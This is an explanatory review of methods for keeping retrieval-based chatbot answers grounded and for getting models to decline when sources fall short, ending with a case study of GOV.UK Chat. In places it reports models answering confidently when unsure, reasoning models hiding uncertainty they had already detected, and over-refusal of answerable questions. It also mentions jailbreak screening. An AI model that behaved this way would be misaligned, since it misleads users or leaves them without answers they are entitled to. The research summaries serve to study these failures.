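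The guarantee applies to all answers together, including those the filter leaves empty, so it doesn't separately cover the answers with text, which are the only ones users see. An earlier study, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), reports the worst case. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, the filter met its 95% target, but only 9.7% of answers had any text, and only 71.7% of those were fully supported. At the 80% target, 70.3% of the answers with text were fully supported. Raising the target therefore made the system answer much less often, with hardly any gain in reliability when it did. A council that advertised the system as "95% reliable" on this basis would be misleading its residents.

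The scoring method probably explains much of this. Rehman and Yeh multiplied the search query's similarity to a passage by the passage's similarity to the claim. The false claim "Applications close on 30 April" would score almost as high as the same sentence with the correct date, so a threshold high enough to remove it also removes many correct claims. The exact percentages are uncertain because both studies had the drafting model label its own claims and samples of 60 questions are small.

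Better scores should allow the method to keep more claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, trained a combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible within the error limit. On medical questions with a 10% limit, the average share of claims kept rose from 24% to 39%, so the method still removed most claims on average.

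Their second method relaxes the error limit for each question so that the answer should keep at least 70% of its claims, then reports the probability that the answer contains no false claims. When they asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, a fixed 90% target for that probability removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the actual success rates. But a paragraph with a 37% chance of containing an error is of little use to an adviser. The probability would be more useful for deciding which drafts staff should check first.

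### Uneven topics and changing questions

Cherian and colleagues also addressed average error rates that hide higher rates on some topics. They sorted biographies by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page and found that the original method's error rate varied with popularity. Their version lets the threshold depend on features of the question, so the system keeps more claims about familiar subjects and fewer about obscure ones. If the features are topic labels, the guarantee holds within each topic, so a council could meet its limit for grants and for planning appeals separately.

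No method can guarantee the error limit for every individual question without strong assumptions about the data or removing so many claims that the answers are useless. Guaranteeing it for each topic is a workable compromise, but each topic needs its own labelled answers. Cherian and colleagues used 5,890 calibration biographies, far more than a small council could label by hand, and relied on a language model for the labels. The group-by-group method in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) can also meet its limit for every group while keeping too few claims to be useful.

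Topic labels don't help when the questions change after calibration. If a flood brings hundreds of requests about emergency housing, the calibration data no longer represent what people ask. Replacing the drafting model can cause the same problem, because the new model makes different mistakes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* by calibrating on answers from GPT-4 and filtering answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, particularly at strict settings, and the drop was largest on maths problems.

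Another test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the success rate fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers brought the rate back to the target, but the threshold became stricter and many more answers were left empty. The scoring methods couldn't separate the planted claims from the true ones, and recalibration doesn't fix that.

Cherian and colleagues' method can adjust for some changes if the operator specifies them in advance. After any other change to the questions or the drafting model, the operator has to label new answers. Labelling is the main burden, since scoring can take little computation. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models matched or beat language models as scorers while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

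### Claims that depend on deleted ones

The original method treats claims as independent, which suits a biography better than an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maths solution that finds two expressions for the slope of a line and sets them equal. The original method correctly removed two wrong steps at the end. But it also removed the second expression for the slope and kept the step that used it, so a reader couldn't tell where that step came from.

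Their stricter standard, coherent factuality, requires every claim to follow from the question, the accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. They use GPT-4o to draw a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that depend on it. The filter may keep a claim only if it also keeps everything that claim depends on. Calibration works as before, except that the options are now these self-contained sets of claims.

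On maths problems, the method met a 90% target under this standard while keeping at least 80% of the claims. Filters that ignored the graph could miss the target. These results are much better than those from the RAG tests, but they are weak evidence about a council's drafts, because maths solutions have unusually clear dependencies and the ordinary filter also removed little from them.

In a grant draft, the rule would stop the filter from keeping "So 12 Mill Lane doesn't qualify" after deleting the sentence that excludes homes built after 1990. The filter could still delete that exclusion and keep "Repair grants go up to £2,000", which doesn't depend on it.

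### Retrieval-Augmented Correction: fixing claims after drafting

Correcting a claim can preserve a fact that filtering would delete. Li and Flanigan (2025) describe Retrieval-Augmented Correction (*RAC*), which reuses the passages from the original search. A language model splits the draft into claims, checks each one against the passages, and labels it true, false or not mentioned. It rewrites only the false claims, then revises the draft to match.

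Correction substantially improves drafts written from memory, but it is a complex step that adds very little when the model already drafts from sources. When Llama 2 7B wrote biographies from memory, correction raised the share of accurate facts from 48.7% to 79.8%. When the same model wrote from retrieved passages, correction raised the share only from 90.2% to 91.5%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with retrieval, the gains were 0.3 and 0.2 points, both within the margin of error.

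On the biographies, the corrected answer also took 3.9 times as long as a plain RAG answer and used three times as many tokens. Earlier correction methods were even slower. EVER, which searches again for every sentence, took 98 times as long as plain generation in the like-for-like comparison, but it reached 96.5% with GPT-4o and retrieval, against 92.9% for RAC.

Li and Flanigan checked 100 corrected answers to TruthfulQA questions and found that every stage had worked in 90 of them. Bad search results caused four of the ten failures. The correction process introduced only one new error, partly because the system leaves true claims unchanged. It introduced more errors when it tried to correct every claim in a draft written from passages.

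RAC as it stands is unsuitable for strict grounding because it keeps claims that the passages don't mention. In the grant draft, RAC would keep "Payment takes about six weeks." It keeps such claims because removing them gave worse results in early experiments, but those experiments rewarded true statements whether or not a retrieved passage supported them.

### Streaming-VR: correcting during drafting

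A model bases each sentence on the previous ones, so an early mistake can spread. Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Real-time Verification and Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, looked at answers with at least one false sentence. Their verifier marked every sentence from the first error to the last as false in 26.3% of these answers on the ASQA dataset and 48.9% on the QuoteSum dataset.

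Streaming-VR checks each sentence as soon as the drafting model finishes it. A small verifier reads the new sentence together with the text before it. If the sentence fails, a stronger model rewrites it, and the next check uses the corrected text. Ko and colleagues compared this with waiting for the full answer and rewriting all of it if any sentence failed.

With five retrieved passages per question, the scores for factual content on ASQA were:

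| Drafting model | No correction | Whole answer rewritten | Streaming-VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31.2 | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7 | 34.2 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 33.9 | 33.9 |

GPT-4o did all the rewriting, and the results were almost the same whichever model wrote the draft. Weak drafts improved, but GPT-4o's own drafts got worse. The drop was larger without passages, where GPT-4o's score fell from 34.8 to 29.4. A council that already uses a strong drafting model may therefore lose accuracy by having the same model correct its work.

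Streaming-VR's advantage over whole-answer correction is efficiency. The correcting model wrote 39.8% fewer tokens on ASQA and 31.5% fewer on QuoteSum. Ko and colleagues couldn't run the three models at the same time, so they inferred the shorter delay from these counts instead of measuring it. They also applied the method to answers that the drafting model had already finished, so the experiment doesn't show how much correcting a sentence early would improve the ones after it.

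### Deleting, weakening or correcting

A system can also weaken a claim until the source supports it. Mohri and Hashimoto's theory allows for this: an answer about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace could retreat from the farm to the town or the state. Their working version only deletes. Which repair is best depends on what is wrong with the claim:

| Draft claim | What the page contains | Repair |
|---|---|---|
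| "Payment takes about six weeks." | Nothing about payment times | Delete it |
| "Repair grants are £2,000." | "Up to £2,000" | Weaken it to "up to £2,000" |
| "Applications close on 30 April." | 31 March | Correct the date |

Weakening the claim to "Applications close in spring" would make it agree with the page, but a resident who relied on it could still miss the deadline.

If the verifier wrongly flags a true sentence, deleting it loses a fact, whereas correcting it may replace that fact with a false one. Since most flags on a good draft are wrong, a cautious system should correct a claim only when it can cite a passage that contradicts it.

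A system can correct its own drafts and still keep the error limit if the calibration answers go through the same correction before anyone labels them, because Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee applies to any drafting system. The filter would then remove the claims that the correction failed to fix. Neither Li and Flanigan nor Ko and colleagues tested this combination. An operator would also have to label a new set of answers after every change to the correcting model.

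## RefusalBench: whether models decline when they should

Sufficiency gates, verifiers and conformal filters all add software around the drafting model. Many developers instead add a line to the model's prompt, such as "If the sources don't contain the answer, reply that you don't know." This instruction takes almost no effort to add and can work well when the answer is plainly absent, but it works much less well when the sources contain something that looks like an answer.

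*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured how more than 30 models respond to sources with a known defect. It appeared at a conference in 2026. An unrelated benchmark with the same name (2026) counts how often models refuse biological research prompts.

### Damaging a question on purpose

Developers can train on a fixed set of test questions, and models can learn its quirks. Muhamed and colleagues therefore built a method that keeps producing new tests. It starts with a question and a passage that answers it, then applies one of 176 written recipes for damaging one or the other. The recipes cover six kinds of defect:

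| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The text mentions a "bat", which could be an animal or sports equipment |
| Contradiction | The text gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks for the chief executive's name, and the text doesn't give it |
| False premise | The question asks about a company's "Mars division", which doesn't exist |
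| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, and the text gives two people's salaries |
| Opinion sought from facts | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the text gives only their dimensions |

Each defect comes in three intensities. A competent model should still answer at the mildest but decline at the other two. In an invented example, the defect is a contradiction about the repair-grant deadline. In the mild version, the page gives 31 March and a notice clearly marked as last year's gives 30 April. In the medium version, two undated pages give different dates. In the severe version, a single page contains both a closing date of 31 March and a statement that applications never close.

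Four language models wrote the damaged versions, and all four had to approve each one. Requiring unanimity was sensible because, on the single-document tests, the models approved 91.0% of their own versions but only 82.1% of one another's. This process produced 1,600 single-document tests, based on 100 questions from Natural Questions, and 1,506 multi-document tests. A human expert checked 180 of each and accepted 93.1% of the single-document tests and 88.3% of the multi-document tests. More than one in ten of the multi-document tests may therefore be faulty, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

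### Noticing a defect and naming it

The prompt told each model either to answer or to return a code for the defect it had found. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy on single-document tasks, at 73.0%, but dropped to 36.1% on multi-document tasks, where DeepSeek-R1 led with 47.4%. These are 2025 models, and none of the leading ones exceeded 80% on both answering and refusing.

A refusal counts as correct only if its code matches the defect, so these scores understate how often the models detected a defect. A model that reports missing information when the documents contradict each other gets no credit, even though it has spared the user a wrong answer. The models often made this error because they used "missing information" as a catch-all, and it made up a quarter of all responses on the single-document tests.

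For a council, declining for the wrong reason is much less serious than giving a wrong deadline, but the reason still affects what an adviser does next. If two pages conflict and the adviser reads that the deadline is missing, they will look for it and may find one of those pages. They would phone the grants team if they read that the pages disagree.

GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it named the defect with just 54.1% accuracy. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. The single-document tests are spread evenly across the three intensities, so these rates imply about 46 unwarranted answers and at least 320 needless refusals.

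The false refusal rate would probably be much lower on ordinary sources. Every answerable question in the benchmark has a mild defect, and GPT-4o had answered all 100 of the undamaged originals correctly. The rate is a better guide to how models behave on an untidy website, where old notices and vague wording are common. Across all the models, those that missed fewer refusals usually made more false ones (the correlation was −0.78), which is roughly what would happen if each developer had set the same threshold for refusing at a different level.

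An operator can't easily correct this by asking the model how confident it is. When Muhamed and colleagues tried this, more than 73% of responses came with the highest possible confidence, while accuracy ranged from 40% to 69%.

RefusalBench reports mixed results on whether larger models are better at refusing, although its summary states that they are not. Refusal accuracy roughly tripled between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and rose from 5.1% to 19.3% across the sizes of OLMo 2. Only the Qwen 1.5 models stayed low at every size, below 17%.

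### Realistic requests

Most requests at work are more complex than a short question with one damaged passage. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that real users put to companies' RAG systems and added detailed instructions about format, tone and how to handle evidence. In 227 cases, the retrieved documents were on the right topic but didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Claude Opus 4.5 declined most often, in 42.7% of these cases, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined in 6.6%.

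Some prompts included instructions for handling missing or conflicting evidence and others didn't, so Miao and colleagues could compare them. When documents conflicted, the instructions significantly improved recognition of the conflict in all 13 models. When evidence was missing, they had a significant effect in only 2 of the 13, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with them. The prompts with and without instructions contained different questions, and only 69 of the missing-evidence cases lacked instructions, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. The difference is still plausible, because conflicting claims appear in the documents, while nothing there indicates that evidence is missing.

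All 13 models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. *The Future of Facts* (2026) put factual questions to newer models, apparently without web search. GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to decline harder questions more often, but Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite never declined. These results suggest that a council should test refusals again if it switches to a cheaper model in the same family, though the questions tested memory and don't show how well these models judge a set of documents.

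*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested question answering over 245 Korean regional policy reports, the setting closest to a council's. Its plain RAG system refused the unanswerable questions but also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. Its five-agent system often hedged on the unanswerable questions, saying that the evidence was missing but then offering related or speculative information. Only 10 of the 100 questions were unanswerable, so the comparison is tentative, but it shows why evaluators should count hedges separately. For example, a system asked how long a grant takes to pay out might say that the page doesn't give a time but that such payments usually take six weeks, and an adviser may remember only the six weeks.

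### Missing evidence and false evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on the same questions with different sets of passages. One set contained the answer, and another lacked the passage with the answer. In a third, software had replaced the correct answer with a plausible false one, for example by changing the name of a singer.

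With an instruction to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered about 1% or less of the questions whose evidence was missing. But they answered 41.6% of the questions whose evidence was false, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Only 3% gave the correct answer. Setiawan also tried four other policies:

| Policy | Answered with false evidence | Answered with full evidence |
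|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with the model's memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Even when the evidence was good, the plain instruction reduced the share of questions answered by 12.4 points, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct.

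Setiawan counts every answer based on false evidence as a failure. This is too harsh for a grounded system, because a model that repeats a false passage is still faithful to its source.

Checking answers against what the model learned in training is poorly suited to local information. Both checks let the answer through if the model learned nothing about the council's grants, and they could block an answer that gives this year's deadline if the model has high confidence in last year's.

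The near-perfect results on missing evidence are harder to reconcile with the 42.7% that Miao and colleagues found for a far stronger model. Setiawan's questions had short factual answers, and the software required every response to fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain". Miao and colleagues' requests were open-ended, came with many other instructions, and included related material that a model could use for a partial reply. Requiring an explicit decision might therefore work better than including a sentence of instruction in a long prompt, although neither study tested this directly.

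### Searching and reasoning

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that giving models a search tool made them slightly worse at declining unanswerable questions, even though a failed search is evidence that the answer isn't there. They gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on the others from 54.7% to 47.7%.

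Much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3 3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell from about 52.7% to 50.2% on average. *DeclineCraft* even found that a single search greatly improved abstention. But repeated searching lowered abstention both in *DeclineCraft* and for o4-mini, which Xie and colleagues allowed up to 19 searches.

The content of the retrieved documents affected abstention much more than whether the models used search. The models correctly abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when all the retrieved documents appeared to support an answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated that the question had no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated this, because people seldom write about what nobody knows. GopherCite had the same difficulty with questions whose true answer is no. Xie and colleagues added ten artificial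 documents per question indicating that it had no answer, but this raised abstention by only 3.6 points.

Changes to the prompt did more. These are the averages for the six models that Xie and colleagues used to test remedies:

| Prompt | Correct abstention | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| Instruction that abstaining is acceptable | 60.2% | 69.9% |
| Examples of good abstentions | 63.4% | 69.6% |
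| Model first judges whether the question is answerable | 61.5% | 69.9% |

All three remedies reduce accuracy by less than two points, which seems worthwhile. They may help a council less, because many of the unanswerable questions in this test have no answer anywhere, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, or are too vague, such as what the capital of Georgia is. A question about payment times is clear and has an answer, but the council hasn't published it.

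GPT-4o mini also abstained less often on an unanswerable question when the previous questions had all been answerable. An adviser who has just received several good answers is therefore more likely to get an unsupported one if the sources don't cover the next question.

The evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, is less consistent. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and similar problems. In two pairs, each made up of a reasoning model and the ordinary model it came from, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that such models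 detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't indicate this in their answers.

Tests with documents don't show the same harm. Allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning changed its refusal accuracy on *RefusalBench* by less than one point. In tests by Miao and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B declined 18.1 points more often than the standard version when evidence was missing. The effect of reasoning probably depends on what the developer rewarded during training, since rewarding only correct answers doesn't encourage a model to decline.

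### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the tests developers use to judge their models can reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Declining earns none, so guessing gives a higher expected score however small *p* is.

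Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than a refusal whenever the search finds nothing useful. User ratings that penalise refusals can add to this incentive.

Their alternative is to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence level between 0 and 1. The average score for answering is then

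*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3, and United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* also gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance scores -0.6.

A council can use the formula in reverse to set a confidence threshold. If a wrong deadline does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. In a grounded system, this must be confidence that the sources support the answer.

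Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the penalty in the instructions. A model can then adjust its caution, and evaluators can test several values of *t* to check whether it does. They also want these penalties in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every prominent leaderboard still rewards guessing.

Guessing is mathematically the best strategy on such tests, but a training experiment is needed to show how much of a model's behaviour comes from these tests.

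### Training a model to decline

*RefusalBench* compares OLMo 2 models before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Refusal accuracy was higher afterwards at every model size, and 3.4 times as high for the 7B model. Trust-Align, which comes from the same paper as the grounded refusal score, applies this technique to answers written from retrieved passages. If the passages don't contain the answer, the preferred response is a refusal.

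Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, on 4,600 worked examples. They then let it practise on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
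| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a correct account of what is missing | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong account | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

This scheme differs from that of Kalai and colleagues because it does not penalise a wrong answer to an answerable question but deducts a point for a needless refusal. A model gains by declining only if the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. The rewards therefore train a model to recognise unanswerable questions, but not to decline when it is unsure of the answer to an answerable one.

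Liang and colleagues compared the trained model with several alternatives:

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Original 3B model with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Trained with no penalty for needless refusal | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
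| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B with five examples in the prompt | 66.2% | 15.0% | 70.8% |

The version trained without unanswerable questions supports Kalai and colleagues' argument. It answered almost everything and got more of the answerable questions right, so on a conventional benchmark it would look like the best of the 3B models.

The penalty for needless refusals also matters. Training without it produced the highest rate of correct refusals, but the model refused more than a third of the questions it could have answered. When training included the penalty, correct refusals rose by almost 59 points over the original model, and false refusals rose by only 1.6. The trained model also correctly explained what was missing for 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6% before training. An adviser could act on such an explanation, as they could on the missing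 facts that CERTIFY names.

The gain was smaller on a test Liang and colleagues hadn't used in training, where correct refusals rose from 30.0% to 40.1%. Most of the training questions had no retrieved documents, and many were maths problems with a condition removed, so the results may not carry over to a drafting system.

Five examples in the prompt gave the original model most of the same improvement in refusals. With those examples, the untrained 32B model refused nearly as many unanswerable questions as Abstain-R1, refused fewer answerable ones and answered far more questions correctly. A council that can afford a larger model should try putting examples from its own pages in the prompt before it pays for training.

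## GOV.UK Chat: refusal in a public service

GOV.UK Chat does roughly the same job for the British government as the invented system does for a council. It answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other services using the pages of GOV.UK, the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, built a first prototype in July 2023 and launched Chat to the public in May 2026. GDS has published much of the design, including where Chat can refuse to answer and what its final check tests for.

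### From question to answer

The fullest description is a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025. One of its sample questions is "How do I apply for a UTR?", which refers to a taxpayer's reference number. According to the record and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the question goes through these steps:

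1. Software looks for patterns typical of personal data, such as an email address or a 16-digit card number. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user.
2. A language model checks whether the user is trying to jailbreak the system, which means tricking it into an inappropriate or harmful response.
3. A language model sorts the question by intent and picks a response strategy from a fixed set. Greetings and requests for advice each have their own strategy, while the UTR question goes on to the search.
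4. A vector search looks through about 700,000 chunks from roughly 100,000 pages. The software then reorders the results to favour current and relevant types of document.
5. Claude Sonnet 4 drafts an answer from the chunks and cites the ones it used.
6. Another call to a language model checks the whole draft. The user sees nothing until the draft passes.
7. The app shows the answer with links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check them.

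GDS splits pages at their headings and gives the drafting model each chunk's parent headings. An exclusion is then less likely to be separated from the rule it limits, as could happen on the repair-grant page.

*About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that the tool "only uses GOV.UK guidance" to answer questions. The prompt instructs the model to do this, but nothing in the published design enforces it in the way that constrained decoding forces ReClaim to copy exact sentences. Matthew Gregory, a lead data scientist on the project, was more careful about the 2023 prototype, writing in a comment below the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that prompting made the system rely "mainly" on the retrieved text.

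### What the last check covers

The check in step 6 concerns advice, language, tone and quality. Examples of what it should exclude, listed in the developer documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, are personal data, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric. Neither this documentation nor DSIT's record describes checking each sentence against the page it cites.

The published design uses groundedness as an evaluation measure. GDS defines it as strictly following the retrieved content, and a language model scores it when the team tests a new version. Live monitoring also flags possible quality problems for staff to review. Evaluation can help engineers find and improve a version of Chat that often goes beyond its sources, but it can't stop an unsupported sentence from reaching the user.

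The exact rules are in a private repository, so one of them may catch some factual errors. But when a member of the House of Lords asked what would keep answers reliable, the minister pointed to the exclusive use of GOV.UK guidance, guardrails against malicious or inappropriate use, and testing by people who try to break the system (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Users therefore have to follow the links themselves to check that the sources support an answer. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some early users believed answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and others thought they would spot any mistake, so neither group had much reason to check. GDS replaced a page of warnings with a series of timed messages that users had to acknowledge. After this change, just under 80% of research participants understood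 that Chat could be inaccurate.

### One check and one message

GDS added the final check after internal testers produced problematic answers that the team didn't think better prompts could prevent. *Output guardrails* (2024), a design record from July of that year, compares three ways to build it:

| Option | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Transparent and flexible | Slow, costly, and likely to hit usage limits |
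| One call for all the rules | Faster and cheaper | Less transparent, and the complex prompt may fail |
| A model trained for the task | Accurate and tailored | Needs many examples, retraining and extra running costs |

The team chose a single call to GPT-4o, which had done well in tests and could be ready for the next pilot.

GOV.UK Chat was designed to show users one general message when an answer failed, rather than name the rule it had broken. According to the design record, this fell short of the design standard elsewhere in the service. By April 2026, the checker was returning the numbers of the rules an answer had broken, so the software had the information needed for a more specific message.

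The record identifies false positives as a risk to the live service. Because the check accepts or rejects the whole answer, the user can lose five good sentences over one misjudged phrase. The team was less concerned about harmful text that the check missed, and considered such misses acceptable in a closed pilot. That reasoning stopped applying when Chat opened to the public. GDS's later report on its pilots gives no rate for false positives or for misses.

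### What 90% accuracy means

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), covers two pilots. The first began on the web in November 2024, and 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. The second ran in the GOV.UK app for four weeks in 2025, and 641 people asked 2,670 questions. Users tried to jailbreak Chat 508 times across the two pilots, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped every attempt.

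Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. GDS attributes the rise to its data scientists and better underlying models. It had moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's and also changed the search and the prompts, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

Subject experts and automated tools both judge the answers. The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains that, for the web pilot, specialists at HMRC, the UK tax authority, scored answers during development, and the team compared Chat's answers with examples written by content designers. The automated tools use a language model to score factual precision, factual recall, relevance and groundedness. Assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content.

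This is a stricter test than checking support alone. A sentence-level verifier would pass a repair-grant draft that omits the exclusion, but an assessor could mark it inaccurate because it is incomplete. GDS notes that "inaccurate" answers often address only part of a question. The 10% therefore includes both harmless gaps and serious errors, and GDS doesn't publish how many there are of each.

Chat answered 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to those answers, 100 in-scope questions would produce about 79 accurate answers, 9 inaccurate ones and 12 non-answers. Those 12 aren't necessarily false refusals, because a question can be in scope even though no page answers it. GDS gives no figure for the opposite error, answering a question that GOV.UK doesn't cover.

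Users' opinions changed less than the accuracy score. In 2023, nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found the prototype useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the app pilot, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied. GDS lists only 45 survey responses for that pilot, too few to detect a modest improvement.

### Clarifying questions and partial answers

The 2023 prototype hallucinated mostly when people asked ambiguous or inappropriate questions. GDS also found that it needed better ways to redirect people when GOV.UK had no answer. By the web pilot, Chat was more cautious, but some people received no answer simply because of how they phrased the question.

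GDS then let Chat ask for clarification. If a user types "Can I get help with childcare?", the answer may depend on the child's age and the parents' income, which a search on those words can't supply. If Chat refused, the user would have to guess what was wrong with the question. Asking for the child's age tells the user what to add, and the reply gives the search more detail.

Clarification doesn't help when the information isn't on GOV.UK. Chat can then give a partial answer, which directs the user to the closest available guidance. GDS states as a principle that acknowledging a limit, or giving no answer, is better than misleading people.

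A partial answer follows this principle only if the user can tell which part is missing. Hedges that admit a gap and then speculate, like those Khoeurn and colleagues found, don't meet that condition. Because assessors penalise incomplete replies, partial answers can raise the answer rate while lowering the accuracy score, so operators need to watch both figures.

GDS reports that the answer rate is "now 88%" but gives no earlier rate and doesn't say whether a clarifying question counts as an answer, so it is unclear how much the new approach helped. Some people also wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records. Chat can't offer this yet, though GDS is working on a way to transfer users to departmental staff.

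### Why users wait for the whole answer

Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer. Users found this acceptable, but in a study with 144 participants, satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster answers. They also liked streaming, where the start of an answer appears while the model is still writing the rest.

Streaming conflicts with step 6, the final check, which needs a complete draft. A user could read a streamed sentence and act on it before the check rejected the answer, and deleting the text afterwards would not undo that.

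Checking each sentence before releasing it, as Streaming-VR does, would be one way round this. That could work for a rule about personal data, because a phone number is recognisable on its own. It would work less well for advice, since several neutral sentences can add up to a recommendation. A missing exception is harder still to catch, because the checker can't confirm that it is missing until the answer ends. GDS expects redesigning its safeguards for streaming to take substantial work and is still only considering the change.

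### The launch and the first outside tests

The Government Digital Service (GDS) made Chat available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users in launch week, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026).

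The publicity was less cautious than the product's own warnings. The government's press release, *Millions to get faster easier access to government support*, promised business owners "instant, reliable answers", but in August the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called Chat experimental.

The first prominent criticism came from Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer who told *The Times* that some of Chat's tax answers were misleading. The reported problems concerned tax-free childcare and capital gains tax (Horton, 2026, *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*).

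Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026) describes the childcare exchange, in which Chat was asked how a £1,000 rise in income from £99,000 would affect somebody's eligibility. Chat reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level. In fact, parents lose eligibility if their expected adjusted net income, a tax measure that can differ from salary, is over £100,000.

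An income of exactly £100,000 isn't over the limit, so Chat's conclusion may have been correct. But the person was one pound away from losing the entitlement and didn't learn that the limit existed. Chat also didn't ask whether the £99,000 was salary or adjusted net income. A verifier with the right page might have rejected an unqualified claim that the scheme has no limit, but the words "affecting them at that level" make the reported claim defensible. It would have been better for Chat to ask about the person's income and state the threshold than for a verifier to block the sentence.

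DSIT rejected the criticism, telling National Technology News that Chat had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). Its position is defensible on eligibility at £100,000. The omission is harder to defend, because GDS's own assessors can mark an incomplete answer as inaccurate.

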